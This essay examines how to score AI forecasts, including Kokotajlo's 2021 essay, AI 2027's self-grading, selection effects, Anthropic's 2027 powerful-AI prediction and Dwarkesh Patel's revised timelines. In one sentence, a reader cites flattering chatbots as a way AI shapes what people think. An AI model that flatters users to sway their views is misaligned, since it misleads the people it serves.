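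| Grade | Claims about 2022 | Claims about 2023 | Claims about 2024 | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Ambiguous or near miss | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

Spicer counted 8 near misses and 6 wrong claims, but a reader noticed that he had added them up incorrectly. The share of correct claims fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as expected in a story where each year builds on the last. A generous grader who counted every near miss as correct would raise the overall share from 54% to 80%.

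Spicer multiplied the two scores to get "smartness", a measure he took from an earlier report on the predictions of famous futurists. Kokotajlo averaged 3.37 out of 10. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov had averaged 2.50, though his predictions looked 36 years ahead on average.

The measure rewards long shots, because a wrong claim scores zero however reckless it was. A claim of difficulty 5 with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 3.0, while a claim of difficulty 2 with a 70% chance has an expected score of 2.8. This flaw would matter if forecasters knew about it in advance.

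Spicer spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. He knew the outcomes when he judged how hard each claim had been to predict, and events tend to look more predictable after they happen. He also changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was about to publish *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. When Spicer had OpenAI's o3-mini grade the claims for 2022 and 2023, its correctness scores differed from his by an average of 0.75 on a scale that goes up to 2, partly because the model couldn't search the web.

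One of the claims that most impressed Spicer was that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5×10²⁵ operations. He first cited as evidence a model that had used 3.5×10²⁴, about a fourteenth as many. Spicer changed his evidence after a reader pointed out the gap and suggested Grok-2, which used 3×10²⁵. The claim was roughly right, but he had marked it right before he had good evidence for it.

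### Claims on which graders disagree

Kokotajlo went through the essay himself in an interview published by Collier (2026) as *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He readily admitted several mistakes, including a claim that Spicer had praised.

| Claim | Case for a hit | Case for a miss |
|---|---|---|
| No substantially bigger models in 2024 | Spicer ranked it among the three most impressive claims | Collier said companies had trained some bigger ones |
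| Restrictions on chip exports to China in 2024 | The United States did impose them | It did so in 2022 |
| Many new chip factories end the shortage by 2024 | Companies had started building many | The shortage got worse |
| AI learns to play the board game Diplomacy well in 2025 | An AI called Cicero did | It did so in 2022, and games were not how companies built agents |
| A surge in AI propaganda | Its true extent is hard to measure | Kokotajlo said he had "basically missed this" |

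The propaganda claim shows how many outcomes a vague forecast can fit. Kokotajlo conceded that it was wrong, but also thought the effect might be exactly as large as he had predicted without anyone realising. A reader of the interview argued that Kokotajlo had been right, because flattering chatbots, automated content removal and recommendation systems also shape what people think. If those count, it's hard to imagine how the claim could have failed in 2026.

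The chip controls raise a different problem, because Kokotajlo foresaw this major policy about a year before it happened but dated it almost two years too late. Readers could have learned from his essay that controls were coming, but anyone who relied on its date to prepare for them would not have been ready in time.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the essay's technical claims held up and its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. For instance, the essay predicted that the internet would split into separate ideological networks, and it didn't. Spicer had a similar impression. There are exceptions, since the essay was right about the export controls, a political decision, and wrong about chip factories and video games, which were industrial and technical predictions. Nardo's reading isn't fully independent, because it draws on both Spicer's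 grading and Kokotajlo's.

Still, the distinction affects how far to trust the same forecaster on other subjects. Nardo thinks politics will increasingly decide how AI develops, and nobody can forecast politics by extending a line on a graph. *AI 2027* forecast that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

### Grading AI 2027

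In February 2026, the AI Futures Project published its own grades for the scenario's 2025 predictions. It estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, averaged over categories. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, so that category weighs heavily in both figures. The group preferred to average over categories even though this gave it the lowest grade, which counts in its favour.

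The scenario predicted that the best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, though they had expected the leading company to be 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, and the actual lead was at most about two months. They also noted that their description of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it, so it earns them no credit as a forecast.

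A critic on the AI blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The authors estimated that the boost AI gave to AI research was only 17% of what they had predicted. That boost drives the rest of the scenario, so it arguably deserved the most weight.

Nine months later, this weakest part of the record looked like the strongest. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, and METR's could be wrong, but a reader who had judged *AI 2027* in February would have had to reverse that judgment on the most important point.

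The scenario's title is also ambiguous as a forecast. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, while their medians were somewhat later. The two are consistent because a distribution with a long tail of later dates has a median after its peak. But many people will credit the title if AGI arrives in 2027, and the authors can fairly cite their medians if it doesn't. Scoring the full distribution would avoid this ambiguity.

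The authors have also changed their forecasts several times. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed and that they were "somewhat more confident". Three months later they revised their timelines drastically. Their updates are dated and public, so a scorer can assess what they believed at each point, not only the forecast that turned out best.

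### The best of 100 guessers

Kokotajlo got 19 of 35 claims right, or 54%. That is higher than the rate in two other sets of forecasts, though the claims may not have been equally difficult. HN Predictions' *The Ledger* tracks forecasts made on the discussion site Hacker News since 2008, and 41% of the 5,807 it has graded came true cleanly. The annual State of AI Report's 69 forecasts, which looked only a year ahead, produced 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses by its own grading, or 48% full hits.

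Now imagine 100 forecasters who each make 35 independent claims, and suppose that every claim has a 41% chance of coming true. They average about 14 hits. Any one of them has an 8% chance of getting 19 or more, so about eight of the 100 will match Kokotajlo's score. The chance that a given forecaster gets at least 22 is only 0.74%, but the chance that the best of them does is

$$P(\text{best} \ge 22) = 1 - (1 - 0.0074)^{100} \approx 52\%$$

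The winner will therefore probably have a hit rate of about 63%. People who hear only about the winner will see someone who beats the usual rate by half, but the same person should expect to get 14 of the next 35 claims right.

Suppose instead that one of the 100 is skilled and gets 60% of such claims right. That person has a 44% chance of reaching 22 hits, but on average 0.7 of the 99 ordinary forecasters will reach it too. Someone with 22 hits therefore has only about a 37% chance of being the skilled one. If they reach 22 again on 35 new claims, the chance rises to 97%. The second record is stronger evidence because the forecaster wasn't selected for doing well on it.

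*AI 2027* is that second record for Kokotajlo, so its grades are better evidence of his skill than further praise for the 2021 essay. The discount for selection may be smaller in his case, since there were probably far fewer than 100 comparably detailed scenarios in 2021. But his claims weren't independent. He told Collier that he had looked at Ajeya Cotra's work and extended the trend towards larger models, and several of his hits follow from that one correct prediction. When claims are correlated, luck is more likely to produce a very high or very low score. He also said he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years".

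### Forecasts that can only come true early

Track records can also mislead when forecasts are graded before their deadlines. A forecast that something will happen by 2029 can be graded correct as soon as it happens, but it usually can't be graded wrong until the deadline. HN Predictions has already graded 169 forecasts whose window ends in 2029, and 162 of them (96%) came true. That percentage doesn't measure the forecasters' accuracy, because another 3,876 forecasts for the same year haven't been graded yet.

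The same thing happens with predictions about AI. Someone who says in 2025 that AI will do ten remarkable things by 2030 may have four hits and no misses by 2026. A fair grader would count only forecasts whose deadlines have passed, or compare the hits so far with the number the forecaster should have expected by then.

The site also shows how easily a correct forecast can look like foresight. It displays the words "Predicted it" beside Anthropic's stock market listing of 19 November 2026 and quotes a forecast made on 12 November. Anthropic had filed for the listing in October, so it was already widely known by then. Another highlighted forecast, that "Bitcoin will crash in 2026", has no threshold for how large a fall would count as a crash.

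People who retell a successful forecast tend to leave out its misses. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summed up the 2021 essay as "He got it all right". The post immediately listed exceptions, including the date of the chip controls and the predicted propaganda that had not appeared, but the summary is much easier to remember and repeat than the list that followed.

### Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027

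In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The company meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on their own for days or weeks. In late 2025 Ryan Greenblatt gave this forecast about a 6% chance of coming true in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, but he thought Anthropic deserved some credit for making a prediction at all.

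It was hard to tell how confident Anthropic was, because it wrote "we expect" in its blog post but only that such systems "could emerge" by then in its formal submission. Greenblatt assumed Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%. On that assumption, Anthropic scores 3.1 bits more than he does if powerful AI arrives on time, and he scores 0.9 bits more if it doesn't. If Anthropic meant 25%, the figures are 2.1 and 0.3. Anthropic could therefore cut its penalty for being wrong by almost two-thirds by choosing the "could" reading over the "expect" reading after the fact.

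It is reasonable to reward people for publishing forecasts, because someone who stays silent can never be wrong. If every forecaster gets the same bonus whatever they predict, reporting their honest probability still gives them the best expected score under a proper scoring rule. But attention depends on the prediction, and an early date gets more of it than a late one. A company that sells AI may also benefit when investors and officials believe that very powerful AI is close.

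So Greenblatt's "some credit" makes sense as credit for openness, separate from credit for accuracy, and the amount should depend on how much of the forecast outsiders can check. Anthropic's forecast was hard to check because it left Greenblatt to supply the probability, a more exact definition and a deadline. He would call the forecast clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously couldn't almost fully automate any of AI research, most remote research work in other fields, or most remote white-collar jobs.

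Greenblatt also wanted predictions that people could check sooner. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made one when he predicted that AI would write 90% of code by about September 2025. Greenblatt thought this hadn't come true and that the share of code written by AI was a poor measure anyway. AI was probably already writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed, but they reported speed-ups of only 20% to 40%.

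Greenblatt therefore worked out what Anthropic ought to expect along the way. He took the timeline in *AI 2027*, compressed it to 60% of its length and worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027:

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Length of engineering tasks AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
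| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | |
| *Greenblatt's own forecast for December 2026* | *1.75 times* | *Nearly a day* |

These checkpoints are useful even though Anthropic never endorsed them. METR's November results put the time horizon of the best public models at about 40 hours. Greenblatt guessed that horizons on a company's internal tasks were half as long as METR's, which gives about 20 hours, or half a working week. That is beyond the March checkpoint but well short of June's. But Anthropic's staff informally reported becoming about 12 times as productive, which, if accurate, would be far ahead of the September checkpoint.

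Progress on both measures was faster than Greenblatt had expected, but neither measure shows that AI can replace Anthropic's researchers. The company said that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, which still leaves most of the work to people. Anthropic also wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that "we are not there yet" on AI that can build its own successor.

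The prediction was still open in early December. Greenblatt had said in advance that if results in June matched the checkpoint, he would raise his probability from 6% to about 15%. That is a change of 1.5 bits, and he could make it a year before his deadline. If Anthropic had published its own checkpoints, it could have gained or lost that much credit by the summer, and nobody could have objected that a critic had invented them.

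### What credit buys

A good record brings a forecaster readers. About a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks, according to Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, and video versions got millions of views. The scenario's introduction lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed it, so the 2021 essay directly supported the case for taking the scenario seriously.

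Credit can also bring political influence. US Vice President JD Vance indicated in an interview that he had read *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's blog.

How much weight to give the earlier record is less clear. When Collier asked how far the essay should move her towards trusting him in general, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He pointed out that *AI 2027* has a shorter horizon but must predict more technological transitions correctly, including entirely new AI designs and an intelligence explosion. His record on chatbots and agents is good evidence that he can work out the next step from existing technology, but much weaker evidence that he can predict how governments would react to a superintelligent AI, which the scenario also covers.

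### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

A forecaster can also gain or lose standing by publicly changing their mind. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had long been more sceptical than many of his guests about how soon AI would match people, and once said in a Limitless Podcast interview that the chance of AGI by 2040 was 60%. On 13 November 2026, Patel (2026) announced in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his view. Earlier that year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

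His main reasons were METR's findings at Anthropic and how quickly AI had gone from failing school mathematics contests to solving a Millennium Prize problem. AI still showed little sign that it could ask deep new questions in mathematics. But he argued that AI research depends less on such questions, because companies mostly want methods that measurably improve their models and care little about theory for its own sake.

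Patel's announcement drew some ridicule. One commenter said it didn't match what they saw at work and asked whether he had a real job in which he used AI. Patel answered this and other criticisms in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He pointed out that he had spent a year and a half arguing that models' inability to learn on the job limited their usefulness. He still thought models were worse than people at almost everything, but he now claimed that AI research was one of the exceptions and that progress there would spread.

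Criticism also came from the other side. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the people revising their forecasts after METR's report were mostly making up for not revising them sooner. He asked what they had expected a report from inside Anthropic to say. He still welcomed the direction of the change and wrote that past failures matter less than what happens next.

A well-calibrated forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance should later raise it to 80% at most a quarter of the time, because the event has to happen in about four-fifths of the cases that reach 80%. One such jump is unremarkable, but several in the same direction on different questions would suggest that the forecaster reacts too slowly. Nobody can apply this test to Patel's essay, because he described his old and new views mostly in dates and gave few probabilities.

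It's also hard to say what he gained. His essay was widely discussed, but he already had a large audience. The admission was probably less risky for his reputation than it would have been a year earlier, because the *AI 2027* team had announced its own large revision three days before. A forecaster who admits an error alone takes a bigger risk and gives readers better evidence of independent judgment.

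Two weeks after the essay, Patel hosted a debate between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, which he summarised in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They mainly disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave this about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. With Kokotajlo's figure taken as 50%, he will outscore Erdil by 1.3 bits if it happens, and Erdil will outscore him by 0.7 bits if it doesn't. Erdil also made predictions that people can check much sooner. He expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed.
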